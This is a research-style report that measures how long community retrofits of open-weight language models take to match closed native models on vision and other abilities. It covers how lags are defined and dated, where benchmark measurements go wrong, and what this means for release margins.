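# How long open retrofits take to match native vision, long-context and tool-use models

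## What a retrofit is and why its timing matters for releasing weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine how it does so, and its developer sets them through long and expensive training. Some companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic with Claude. Others, including Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, have put the weights of many of their models online for anyone to download.

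A retrofit is an ability that someone adds to a model after its developer has published it. Companies with private ("closed") models have often been first to sell abilities that go beyond short exchanges of text, such as vision (accepting images), long context (working through a book or a large body of code in one go) and tool use (calling other programs, like a search engine). People who have downloaded the weights of an open model then try to add the same abilities to it.

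If a closed model gains an ability today, when will people who have only open weights get it, and has that wait shortened since 2023? The answer matters most to a developer about to publish weights, because published weights can't be recalled.

### Why nobody can take weights back

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune, which means train further on new data. "Open source" traditionally also includes the code and data that went into the product. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models people call open source are only open-weight. The difference hardly matters for retrofits, because adding vision to a model requires its weights but not its original training data.

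After launching a closed model, the developer can still update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor usage, or shut the system down, according to Zhang's (2026) *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. All of these options depend on the model running on machines that the developer controls. Once other people have copies on their own machines, the options are "lost permanently", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this.

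So a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. It can, however, widen access in stages before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese company Z.AI, describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then Z.AI offered broader access over the internet, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. On 29 October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.AI cannot withdraw the model in response to that finding.

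Open release can still be the right choice. AISI's own researchers use open weights for some of their safety work, and a hospital or a ministry can run an open model without sending its data to anyone. But before release, the developer has to estimate everything it wants to know about the model's future.

### Native models and retrofits

The released language model on which somebody builds a retrofit is called the backbone. What the builder adds depends on the ability:

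- For vision, an image encoder (a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers) and a connector that converts those numbers into the form in which the language model receives words, followed by training on pictures paired with text.
- For long context, a change in how the model keeps track of word positions, usually with further training on long documents, so that it can handle more text than its developer trained it for.
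- For tool use, training on sample requests to outside programs, so that the model writes requests in a fixed format that ordinary software can carry out.

LLaVA-1.5, from October 2023, is a good example of a retrofit. Its paper, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), names Vicuna v1.5 as the underlying language model. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) explains that Vicuna v1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, and that LLaVA-1.5 joins it to OpenAI's image encoder CLIP through a small two-layer connector. Epoch AI dates Llama 2, a text-only model, to 18 July 2023. About three months later, a model built on it could answer questions about pictures, and Meta had done none of the vision work.

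That makes LLaVA-1.5 a community retrofit, meaning that people other than the backbone's developer added an ability to published weights. "Community" here includes university groups and rival companies as well as hobbyists. These builders choose among the available backbones. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the original LLaVA paper, says the team chose Vicuna because no other publicly available model followed instructions as well. Every stronger open release therefore gives retrofitters a better starting point.

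A developer retrofit is an ability that a developer adds later to its own released backbone. Meta published its Llama 3 models as text models, then released Llama 3.2 Vision in two sizes in September 2024. According to the Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo*, the smaller one is probably a modified Llama 3 8B and the larger one comes from the 70B model. The post also covers Molmo, a family of vision models from the research institute Ai2 that includes both developer and community retrofits. The largest Molmo is a community retrofit because Ai2 built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2. Another is a developer retrofit because Ai2 built it on its own language model, OLMoE.

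A native model is one whose developer trained it for an ability, such as vision, before releasing it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which takes in images and text in a single stream, is one example. Researchers often use "native" more narrowly. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training one model from scratch on images and text together. GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier vision model, may not meet that definition because, according to Interconnects, OpenAI likely started from a finished language model and attached an image encoder. The wider sense works better for a question about dates, because buyers had the ability on the day of release, however OpenAI added it.

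The narrower sense is relevant to how well a retrofit can ever perform. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) uses LLaVA to illustrate "late fusion", in which image features pass through a thin connector into a language model that stays fixed, and warns that this limits how well the combined model can relate pictures to words. The warning does not cover every retrofit, since Ai2 updated all of Molmo's parameters during training, including the language model's.

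An open native model is a native model whose weights the developer publishes. One example is Llama 4, which Meta announced in April 2025 as the start of "a new era of natively multimodal AI innovation" (title cited in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, 2026). A release like this can close the gap to the closed models immediately, without a retrofit.

### What a test at release misses

Before publishing weights, a careful developer tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm. The test measures the model as it is at the time, and retrofits change it afterward.

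Qwen 2 was a text model that did not accept photographs, so Alibaba could not have measured how well it located objects in them. Molmo, which is built on Qwen 2, can point to the exact pixels where an object appears. Interconnects reports that neither Claude nor ChatGPT could do this at the time, and expects the skill to help with agents that operate websites. The retrofit went past the closed models in this one narrow respect, so a developer who looked only at what those models could already do would also have missed the skill.

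Retrofits can also undo a safeguard. One of the more durable safeguards for open weights is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that later users can't recover it from the model. Tse and colleagues rate this method highly but note that a model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use one it finds with a search tool. A developer who filters the data and then tests the model without tools will get a reassuring result, but a tool-use retrofit may partly undo the protection. Long-context retrofits raise the same concern because they let users paste in more documents.

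Limited evidence suggests that adding vision does little harm to a model's other abilities. This matters because a retrofit that made the model worse at everything else might not raise the overall danger much. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on text alone and then continued its training with images. The model's text performance stayed within a point of a text-only control. At larger scale, Interconnects found that scores on tests of knowledge did not change in the best vision retrofits, but suspected that vision made other refinements harder. It also reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a worse answer to a simple estimation puzzle when an irrelevant image was attached.

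Some developers have begun to test for what others might do with a model after its release. Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, OpenAI measured the model's biological capabilities before and after training intended to raise them as far as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's account of the exercise, explains that because the company could not meaningfully intervene after release, it gave more weight than before to what the model would add to existing technology. Tse and colleagues want developers to make it standard practice to judge weights by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from them. This is better than testing only the model as released, but it measures what one team can do with the methods it knows in the weeks before publication. It reveals little about what the model could do with an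 image encoder that somebody attaches a year later.

Tse and colleagues also recommend a fresh test whenever a model's tools, training or architecture change materially. That works for the developer's own changes, but the developer may never hear of changes made by others, and a bad result would come too late to act on. Written policies also lack detail here. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on how their capability assessments allow for later enhancements. One company got 25% on that item because it said it takes such enhancements into account but gave little detail on how.

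### The release margin

The remedy is a release margin, an allowance between a model's measured capability at release and a danger threshold, to cover gains made afterwards. If a developer decides that a model scoring 60 on some test would be too dangerous to publish, and its own model scores 45, the margin is 15 points. Whether that is enough depends on what people will add to the model and how soon. Tse and colleagues agree in principle that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one, but they do not say how much lower.

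How long retrofits take is one of the few things a developer can look up when deciding how much margin to leave. If community builders usually match a closed model's vision within a few months, the best closed vision model on sale today is a fair guide to what the new backbone will soon be able to do, and the margin has to cover that now. If they usually take two years, the backbone will still gain the ability, because its weights stay in circulation, but the world will have changed by then. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the closed systems to prepare before the same capabilities spread without safeguards.

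The risk a retrofit adds depends partly on when open native models are released. If another company will publish a model with strong vision next spring, a retrofit that reaches the same level next summer adds little to what a malicious user could already download. If no such release is coming, retrofitting the backbone may be the only route to the ability, and the backbone's developer bears more of the responsibility. Defenders need to know when the ability becomes available by any route, and a developer deciding whether to release its weights also needs to know how long a retrofit would take.

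### Published gaps count every open model

Several groups publish figures that seem to answer this question by measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index and measures how long ago the best closed model scored what the best open model scores now. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the same kind of figure for Epoch's index of cyber skills. AISI ran its own cyber tests and paired each open model with the closed model that performed most like it. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, measures the time between the first closed and the first open model to pass each score on 17 benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks up when a closed model first reached the score of each new open release on an index from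 the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Source | What it compares | Test | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter rule for "caught up" |
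| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with the earlier closed frontier | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | First closed and first open model past each score | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
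| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights out 4 November 2026) with Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release |

These open-closed gaps compare all open models with all closed ones. Z.AI trained GLM and Moonshot trained Kimi, the open models named in the table. The gaps therefore show how fast one well-funded company can follow another, not how fast outsiders can add an ability to existing weights.

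For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The LessWrong post gives this interval as 4.3 months and Raschka gives it as 130 days. Both figures are sound measurements of an open-closed gap, but the interval includes no community retrofit because DeepSeek built R1 itself.

Measuring the gap between open and closed models on a single ability still doesn't isolate retrofits. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models were about 7 months behind closed ones on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. That figure combines open native models with retrofits.

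Community retrofits are a subset of open models, so the first open model to reach a given score on a test arrives no later than the first community retrofit to reach it. If the retrofit lag and the open-closed gap are measured from the same closed model, the lag is at least as long as the gap. This may not hold when the gap comes from a general index and the lag from a vision test, because the open-closed gap on vision may be longer or shorter than the gap on the index.

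Broad estimates of how far open models trail conflict on whether the gap has shrunk. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, put the gap at under a year and shrinking. AISI found that open models trailed by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in its later tests. Epoch's average rose slightly, from 3 months to 4, and the LessWrong post has the gap at its smallest in January 2025 and growing since. Part of the difficulty is that, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, every benchmark belongs to a particular era and no single set can fairly measure models from all of them. A record of retrofits from 2023 to 2026 faces the same difficulty, and it also needs to time each ability separately until a community retrofit reaches the score.

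## How to define and date the lag

The catch-up lag is the number of months between two releases: the first native model to reach a certain score on a benchmark, and the first community retrofit to reach the same score. With s for the score,

L(s) = t_retrofit(s) − t_native(s)

The lag at score s is t_retrofit(s) − t_native(s), where t_native(s) is the release date of the earliest native model that scores s or more, and t_retrofit(s) is the release date of the earliest community retrofit that does. Most of the effort goes into choosing the benchmark and finding the two dates.

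### The benchmark and the thresholds

The benchmark should test the ability that people add to the backbone, but vision benchmarks usually test other things too. MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images, also tests general knowledge. The LLaVA project (2024) used one training recipe to add vision to backbones of different strength. The resulting models scored 35.1 on MMMU with Vicuna 7B, 41.7 with Llama 3 8B, and 49.1 with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 110B. Better language models made better vision models, so a shrinking gap on MMMU partly reflects progress in text. MMMU is still useful to a developer who wants to know what the finished combination can do, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how fast people are getting better at attaching image encoders.

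Whether a gap exists can depend on the benchmark. On 10 May 2024 the LLaVA team listed its 110B model ahead of GPT-4V on AI2D, a test of science diagrams (80.4 against 78.2), but well behind it on MMMU (49.1 against 56.8). The team disclosed that it had trained on AI2D's training questions, which resemble the test questions, so MMMU is the better evidence.

The researcher should fix the score thresholds before looking at any dates. The LessWrong post on open and closed models mostly sets one every five percentage points, starting at 5%. Thresholds near the guessing rate are uninformative, since a model that picks at random on a four-option test scores about 25%. If the same native model is the first to reach several thresholds and the same open model is the first to match it on all of them, the post counts them as one data point for that benchmark, so that one pair of models can't dominate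 the average.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag without fixed thresholds. It takes each open model that beat all earlier open models on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 of 324, and finds the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score. A five-point grid would give a lag at least as long, because an open model that scores 51 counts as reaching 50, and the first closed model to reach 50 may be months older than the first to reach 51.

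The grid is still the better tool for retrofits because it keeps thresholds that no retrofit has reached. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 and trailed a closed model of equal strength by 3.4 months. The best closed model scored 60, a level no open model had reached, so the chart has no point for it and yaroslavvb mentions it only in a note.

### Two dates and a subtraction

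t_native(s) is the earliest release date among native models that score s or higher on the benchmark. The same rule gives the date for community retrofits. Release date means when people could first use the model, since testers may not get to it until months later.

R1 crossed several thresholds 130 days after o1-preview did, an open-closed gap of 4.3 months at 30.4 days per month. The catch-up lag would instead run from o1-preview's date to the date the first community retrofit crossed the same thresholds.

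The end date can also be vague. When the LLaVA team announced its new models on 10 May 2024, it wrote that the code, data and model "will be made publicly available". The best end date is the day the retrofit's weights went online, because a model is of little use to outsiders until they can download it. If only the announcement is dated, that should be noted in the record.

If no retrofit has reached s when data collection ends, the researcher should record the lag as longer than the time elapsed so far, rather than entering zero or omitting the row. Statisticians call such an entry right-censored. On 10 May 2024, for example, GPT-4V scored 56.8 on MMMU in LLaVA's tables, and no open model there scored above 50.1. Counting from September 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-4V to paying users, the entry for a threshold of 55 would have been "more than 7.5 months".

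### GPT-4's vision has three start dates

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, as ZME Science (2023) reported that day. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, described a model that accepts images and included scores on vision benchmarks. It also described image input as a research preview, closed to the public, that OpenAI was preparing with a single partner.

Some people used it in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind people, tested the feature with nearly 200 users from March to early August. By September its test group had grown to 16,000.

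OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), on 25 September 2023, that ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers would get image input over the following two weeks, with developers to follow. Developers got it at the company's DevDay conference on 6 November (Crouse, *OpenAI DevDay*, 2023), when OpenAI offered GPT-4 Turbo with vision as an API preview.

Subtracting each of the three start dates from the same end date shows how much the choice matters. In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the 72B version of LLaVA-OneVision, a later retrofit from the LLaVA family, at 56.8 on MMMU, the same score listed for GPT-4V in LLaVA's tables. The project's release notes, carried on the software index Ecosyste.ms, date LLaVA-OneVision to 6 August 2024.

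| GPT-4's vision becomes available to | Date | Months until 6 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody beyond a test partner (announcement) | 14 March 2023 | 16.8 |
| Paying ChatGPT users | 25 September 2023 | 10.4 |
| Developers | 6 November 2023 | 9.0 |

Another retrofit may have reached 56.8 before LLaVA-OneVision did, so these vision lag figures are all provisional. But the choice of start date alone changes the lag by nearly eight months, which is longer than most published estimates of the whole gap between open and closed models.

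Each date suits a different question. Rival researchers knew from March that GPT-4V's abilities were achievable, and could start copying them. From November, anyone with a developer account could run GPT-4V over thousands of images automatically, for benchmarking or for harmful purposes. September fits the definition of the catch-up lag best, because a model's release is the day its developer lets the public use it. None of these dates shows how long OpenAI itself had the ability, since it finished training GPT-4V in 2022.

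Counting from September 2023, when OpenAI's subscribers could first show GPT-4 a picture, makes the catch-up lag negative for any score the first LLaVA could reach. That model was working by 19 April 2023, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about its demo in *LLaVA* and found the results more impressive than those of MiniGPT-4, a similar model. The lag at those scores is about −5 months. Negative values belong in the record because they show that, at that level, the native release gave the public nothing that open weights hadn't already provided. However, averaging them with the long lags at high thresholds gives a number that describes neither group.

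### Filing a gap under its opening or its closing date

To tell whether lags are shrinking, we have to place them on a timeline, and each lag has two possible dates. The 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and R1, for example, can be dated to September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or to January 2025, when R1 matched it. Using the September date makes the measure forward-looking, since the gap is then how long people without access to o1-preview would have to wait. The measure is backward-looking if we use the January date, because the gap is then the age of the closed models that open models had just matched.

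A developer about to publish weights would want to know how long a gap opening now will take to close. This forward-looking answer is the easier one to get wrong, because recent gaps that haven't closed yet have no length to plot. Suppose, for example, that half of all gaps take 4 months to close and half take 12, and that this never changes. When a researcher collects the data in October 2026, every gap that opened in mid-2025 has closed, and the average is 8 months. Among the gaps that opened in April 2026, only the 4-month ones have closed, so the average is 4 months. On a chart, the lag seems to have halved, but only because the slower gaps from April are still open and aren't counted.

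Backward-looking lags avoid this problem because every gap that closed in a given month is complete, whenever it opened. In the made-up example, the average for a recent month is therefore still 8. The LessWrong post uses the backward-looking date for this reason.

For retrofits, the backward-looking series has a different weakness. Its early values are limited because a gap in vision can't be older than native vision itself. If the count starts in September 2023, every gap that closed by March 2024 was at most six months long, however slow retrofitters were. With the made-up numbers, the series would start at 4 months and climb to 8 once native vision was a year old, which a reader could easily mistake for a slowdown. Data from the first year or so after a new ability appears is therefore weak evidence of the trend.

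The backward-looking series also omits gaps that never close. If everyone stopped building retrofits, the series would simply end. It therefore needs an accompanying list of unclosed gaps and their current ages. Researchers can also use that list to correct the forward-looking average with survival analysis, which medical statisticians apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends. This method counts a gap still open after 7.5 months as a lag of more than 7.5 months instead of discarding it.

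### Catch-up lag and retrofit delay

The retrofit delay is the time from the release of a backbone's weights to the first working retrofit of that backbone, regardless of how well the retrofit scores. It is easy to confuse with the catch-up lag, but it is usually much shorter.

Llama 3 is a good case. Meta (2024) released it on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, 8B and 70B (billions of parameters). Both were text models, and Meta wrote that it would add the ability to handle images over the coming months. Others were faster:

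- On 21 April, three days after the release, a team published Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V and described it as the first vision model built on Llama 3.
- On 10 May, after 22 days, the LLaVA team announced a version of LLaVA-NeXT, its current model family, built on Llama 3 8B.
- On 17 May, after 29 days, the Chinese company 360 presented 360VL, which 360 AI Research's *360VL Unlocks Multimodal Capabilities for Llama 3* (2024) calls the first open vision model on the 70B version.

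Meta's own Llama 3.2 Vision followed in September, about five months after Llama 3.

The next generation, Llama 3.1, followed a similar pattern. Meta's paper on it, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is dated 23 July 2024. Ten days later, on 2 August, the Italian university laboratory AImageLab presented a vision model built on Llama 3.1 8B in *Introducing LLaVA-MORE, the first family of Multimodal models built on LLaMA 3.1* (2024).

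All these claims to be first come from the builders. Overlooking a retrofit can only make the delay look too long. For example, someone who knew of LLaVA-NeXT but not Bunny would have put the delay for Llama 3 8B at 22 days instead of 3.

None of these dates shows that a retrofit had matched GPT-4V. LLaVA-NeXT on Llama 3 8B worked after 22 days, but it scored 41.7 on MMMU, 15 points below GPT-4V. It also scored below the 46.7 that the LLaVA team lists for its January 2024 retrofit, which used the larger Yi-34B backbone.

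The catch-up lag splits into two parts, with t_backbone for the release date of the backbone that the first successful retrofit used:

L(s) = [t_backbone − t_native(s)] + [t_retrofit(s) − t_backbone]

The first bracket is the wait for a strong enough backbone. The second is the time the retrofit took, which is at least as long as the retrofit delay for that backbone. If a native model came out in January, a strong enough backbone in September and the retrofit in October, the lag is nine months, of which the retrofit took one.

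The Llama 3 record suggests that the second bracket can last only weeks. Once a recipe exists, the work takes fairly little compute. The LLaVA team reused its earlier training data and trained the Llama 3 version on 16 graphics processors in 15 to 20 hours. A developer whose new backbone is stronger than any earlier open one should therefore worry, even if the historical catch-up lag is long. Most of that lag may have been spent waiting for such a backbone, and its release ends the wait.

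### How the measurement goes wrong

Dating a native model's crossing of a threshold too early, or a retrofit's too late, makes the lag look longer than it was. The opposite errors make it look shorter.

Developers usually report scores from tests set up in a way that suits their own models. For at least one benchmark in the GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI gave the model four worked examples with each question and tuned the prompt's wording on the benchmark's validation questions. An outsider who asks the questions without these steps may well get a lower score. A developer's score may be inflated if it is higher than every independent score for the same model. Retrofitters report their own scores too, so self-reported scores can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is.

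Zhang and colleagues describe at least two ways to score a multiple-choice answer. Some evaluators count the option the model rates most probable as its answer. Others let the model write a reply and mark it correct only if it matches the letter of the right option, so a correct answer phrased differently gets no credit. Both methods are valid, but their scores don't belong in the same table.

The same model can have different scores on the same test. InternVL-1.5, an open vision model, has an MMMU score of 43.1 from Zhang and colleagues and 46.8 in a table in LLaVA's announcement. The announcement also lists the 110B model at 50.1 on MMMU's 900 validation questions in one table and 49.1 in another, so whether a community retrofit crossed a threshold of 50 on 10 May 2024 depends on which table is used. Different portions of a benchmark can also differ in difficulty. Bunny's Llama 3 model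 has reported scores of 42.8 and 39.0 on two portions of MMMU, so it passes a threshold of 40 on only one of them. The only real fix is to take every score from one evaluator who uses one setup throughout, which leaves fewer models to compare.

Even a single evaluator can mismeasure a native model. According to *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, GPT-4V scored close to zero on two standard image captioning tests and lost points on another benchmark because it sometimes refused questions about gender, race or age. By September 2023, blind users of Be My Eyes were requesting 25,000 image descriptions a day from it, so a caption score near zero can't be a fair measure of what it could see. If the lag were dated by those caption tests, almost any retrofit would seem to have caught up at once.

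**Benchmarks published after the native model.** The LLaVA team introduced LLaVA-Bench (Wilder), a test of everyday questions about images, in the same announcement as its May 2024 models. GPT-4V wrote the reference answers, which people then checked, and graded the other models against them. The grading didn't simply favour GPT-4V, since Claude 3 Opus scored 79.7 on the medium-sized version and GPT-4V 78.5. Still, a test built around GPT-4V's answers is an unreliable way to measure how far other models are from matching it.

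More generally, developers can train later models on questions that didn't exist when the native model came out. Zhang and colleagues searched LLaVA's training data for material from more than 20 benchmarks and found that, for several of them, including ChartQA, over 20% of the benchmark overlapped with the training data. They also observe that open models often beat GPT-4V on benchmarks but disappoint in real use. A retrofit that does well on old tests but noticeably worse on new ones may have trained on the old questions. Hard new tests are poor at ranking old models, which all score near the bottom in almost random order. In early 2024, yaroslavvb's rule picked a small model, Solar Mini, as the best open model of its day, ahead of clearly stronger ones such as Llama 2 70B, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

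The measured lag is too short if the evaluator never tested the first native model to cross the threshold, and too long if it never tested the first retrofit to do so. Missing retrofits are probably the more common problem, since anyone can publish one and evaluators have little reason to test most of them. If there is a gap in the list of tested models just before a crossing, the evaluator may have missed an earlier crossing. The LessWrong post excludes a data point if an untested model had probably crossed earlier. This is sensible, but it relies on judgement, and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements.

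**Lucky first crossings.** A score on 900 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a model whose true level is 49% has roughly a 27% chance of scoring 50% or more. If five such models take the test and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 50% is about 80%. The first model to cross a threshold is therefore often one whose true level is slightly below it. Evaluators tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky early crossing and makes the lag look longer. A lucky crossing usually clears the threshold by a point or less, and the next few models of similar strength fall short of it. Rerunning the model is the best check. Where that isn't possible, the crossing date for the next threshold up shows how much the result depends on one lucky score.

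## Vision: open retrofits against GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-5

Community retrofits took about nine months to match GPT-4V on MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions about images, and about seven months to match GPT-4o. Both figures come from MMMU's small validation set. On its much larger test set, the GPT-4V lag was more than fourteen months. GPT-5 was still ahead on MMMU in August 2025, when it and a leading retrofit both came out.

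### How builders attach vision to a text model

A builder starts with two pretrained networks, the backbone and a vision encoder (often trained on captioned pictures), and only has to join them. LLaVA (2024) notes in a post on its architecture that both networks bring knowledge from their earlier training.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, describe the join in InternVL 2.5, a family of vision models from Shanghai AI Laboratory. A picture goes through four steps:

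1. Software cuts the picture into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, in the grid that best fits its shape, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture.
2. The encoder turns each tile into 1,024 lists of numbers, and a merging step packs these into 256.
3. The connector, a small network of two layers, converts each list into the form in which the language model receives words.
4. The language model reads the converted lists together with the words of the question and writes an answer.

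A picture of 896 by 1,344 pixels makes six tiles and one shrunken copy, so the language model receives 7 × 256 = 1,792 lists of numbers. These take up about as much of its input as 1,300 English words. The model needs no redesign, because it already turns every word into a list of numbers before processing it.

The connector starts out as random numbers, so it has to be trained. The LLaVA team trained LLaVA-NeXT, its January 2024 retrofit, in two stages. The first stage trained only the connector, on 558,000 image samples, and kept the encoder and the language model fixed. The second trained the full model on 760,000 instruction samples, each with a picture, a request about it and a good answer. The largest version, on the Yi-34B backbone, took about 30 hours on 32 graphics processors, which would cost less than $2,000 at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour.

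Almost all of the finished model is a language model that someone else trained. In that version, the language model has 34.4 billion parameters, about 99% of the total, while the encoder has 303.5 million and the connector 58.7 million. The finished model also inherits the language model's skills. LLaVA used only English image data, but its language model could already handle Chinese, and LLaVA-NeXT scored 79.0 on the Chinese edition of MMBench, a multiple-choice test of basic visual skills, compared with 73.9 for GPT-4V.

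Part of LLaVA's instruction data came from GPT-4V, the model it was trying to match. The team used two existing collections of GPT-4V's output and had GPT-4V answer 15,000 real requests from users of LLaVA's demo. A native release therefore gives retrofitters a source of training data as well as a target.

InternVL 2.5 follows the same plan with far more data. Its final stage used 16.3 million samples, up from 5.1 million two versions earlier. Its developers found that a few thousand bad samples, such as ones with endlessly repeated sentences, could make the finished model get stuck repeating itself. They also added an optional stage between the other two, in which the encoder keeps training while attached to a fairly small language model. They then moved that encoder to a 72-billion-parameter model without training it again.

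Retrofits of new backbones can appear within days or weeks, partly because a lab can finish its encoder and data before a strong backbone exists. When one is released, only the connector and the final tuning remain.

### What an MMMU score measures

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images that include chemical structures, sheet music and medical scans. Developers can use a validation set of 900 questions to tune their settings, and another 10,500 questions form the test set. Random guessing scores about 22% on the validation set. College seniors who could consult their textbooks but not the internet scored between 76% and 89%.

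Models can answer some MMMU questions without seeing the images. When Yue and colleagues gave text-only models just the questions, GPT-4 scored 33.8 on the test set, and Vicuna-13B, which is the same size and family as LLaVA-1.5's backbone, scored 31.0. LLaVA-1.5, which could see the images, scored 33.6, so vision added about two or three points. MMMU thresholds in the low 30s are therefore useless for dating the arrival of vision, although LLaVA-1.5 could plainly describe a photograph.

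High MMMU scores depend on more than vision. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed 35% to misperceiving the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. A retrofit with a perfect vision encoder would still lose many points because its backbone lacks the required knowledge.

GPT-4V's lead over LLaVA-1.5 was widest on easy questions, where it scored 76.1 against 41.3. On hard questions the scores were 31.2 and 26.7, both close to chance. An overall score can't show whether a retrofit's errors come from poor vision or from weak subject knowledge, for example in chemistry.

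### How long GPT-4V stayed ahead

LLaVA-1.5 came out in October 2023, within weeks of GPT-4V's release to subscribers, and trailed it by 22 points on the MMMU test set. LLaVA-NeXT, also known as LLaVA-1.6, followed on 30 January 2024 and did much better. LLaVA compared its largest version with GPT-4V and with Gemini Pro, which Google had introduced only in December:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Gemini Pro | GPT-4V |
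|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation set | 51.1 | 47.9 | 56.8 |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 46.5 | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| MMBench, English | 79.3 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| MM-Vet (open-ended questions that combine skills) | 57.4 | 64.3 | 67.6 |

LLaVA-NeXT took 4.2 months to catch up with GPT-4V on MMBench and had not caught up on the other three tests. It caught up with Gemini Pro on three of the four tests in under two months, but Gemini Pro was a weaker model that came out later, so matching it quickly shows little about how long a new ability stays exclusive. The catch-up lag has to be measured against GPT-4V, because it was the first native model to reach all of these scores.

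Even the win over Gemini Pro on MMMU is doubtful. The LLaVA team repeated the claim in May 2024, but by then its own results listed LLaVA-NeXT-34B at 46.7, not 51.1. A score of 46.7 is slightly below Gemini Pro's 47.9.

*MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in which one team tested all three models, was less favorable to LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which scored 50.9 against 57.2 for Gemini Pro and 66.3 for GPT-4V. LLaVA-NeXT fell furthest behind on questions with several images in sequence, where it scored 18.5 and GPT-4V scored 62.2.

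InternVL2-Llama3-76B, which Shanghai AI Laboratory announced on 2 July 2024, ended GPT-4V's lead. It is a community retrofit because it joins the laboratory's own encoder to a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Yu and colleagues gave it 68.4, ahead of GPT-4V. Chen and colleagues later measured it at 62.7 on the MMMU validation set, against 56.8 for GPT-4V. Counting from 25 September 2023, the lag on both tests is 9.2 months, about a month shorter than the provisional figure based on LLaVA-OneVision.

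The two benchmarks agree, which is somewhat reassuring. MM-Vet v2 is the better evidence because one team tested every model. GPT-4 grades each free-form answer to its 517 questions against a reference answer. GPT-4V drafted the longer reference answers and people then corrected them, so any bias probably favoured GPT-4V.

The order reverses on the original MM-Vet, where GPT-4V leads InternVL2 by 67.7 to 64.4 in the same table. Those older questions make up 218 of the 517 in the new version, so InternVL2 must have done better on the added ones, by about 71 to 65 if the totals are weighted by the number of questions. If InternVL2 had simply memorised old test material, one would expect its lead to be on the original questions instead, because Yu and colleagues published the new ones after its release.

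InternVL2 was nine points better than GPT-4V on questions that need knowledge but thirteen points worse on maths, so it had not yet caught up on tasks such as reading equations off a page.

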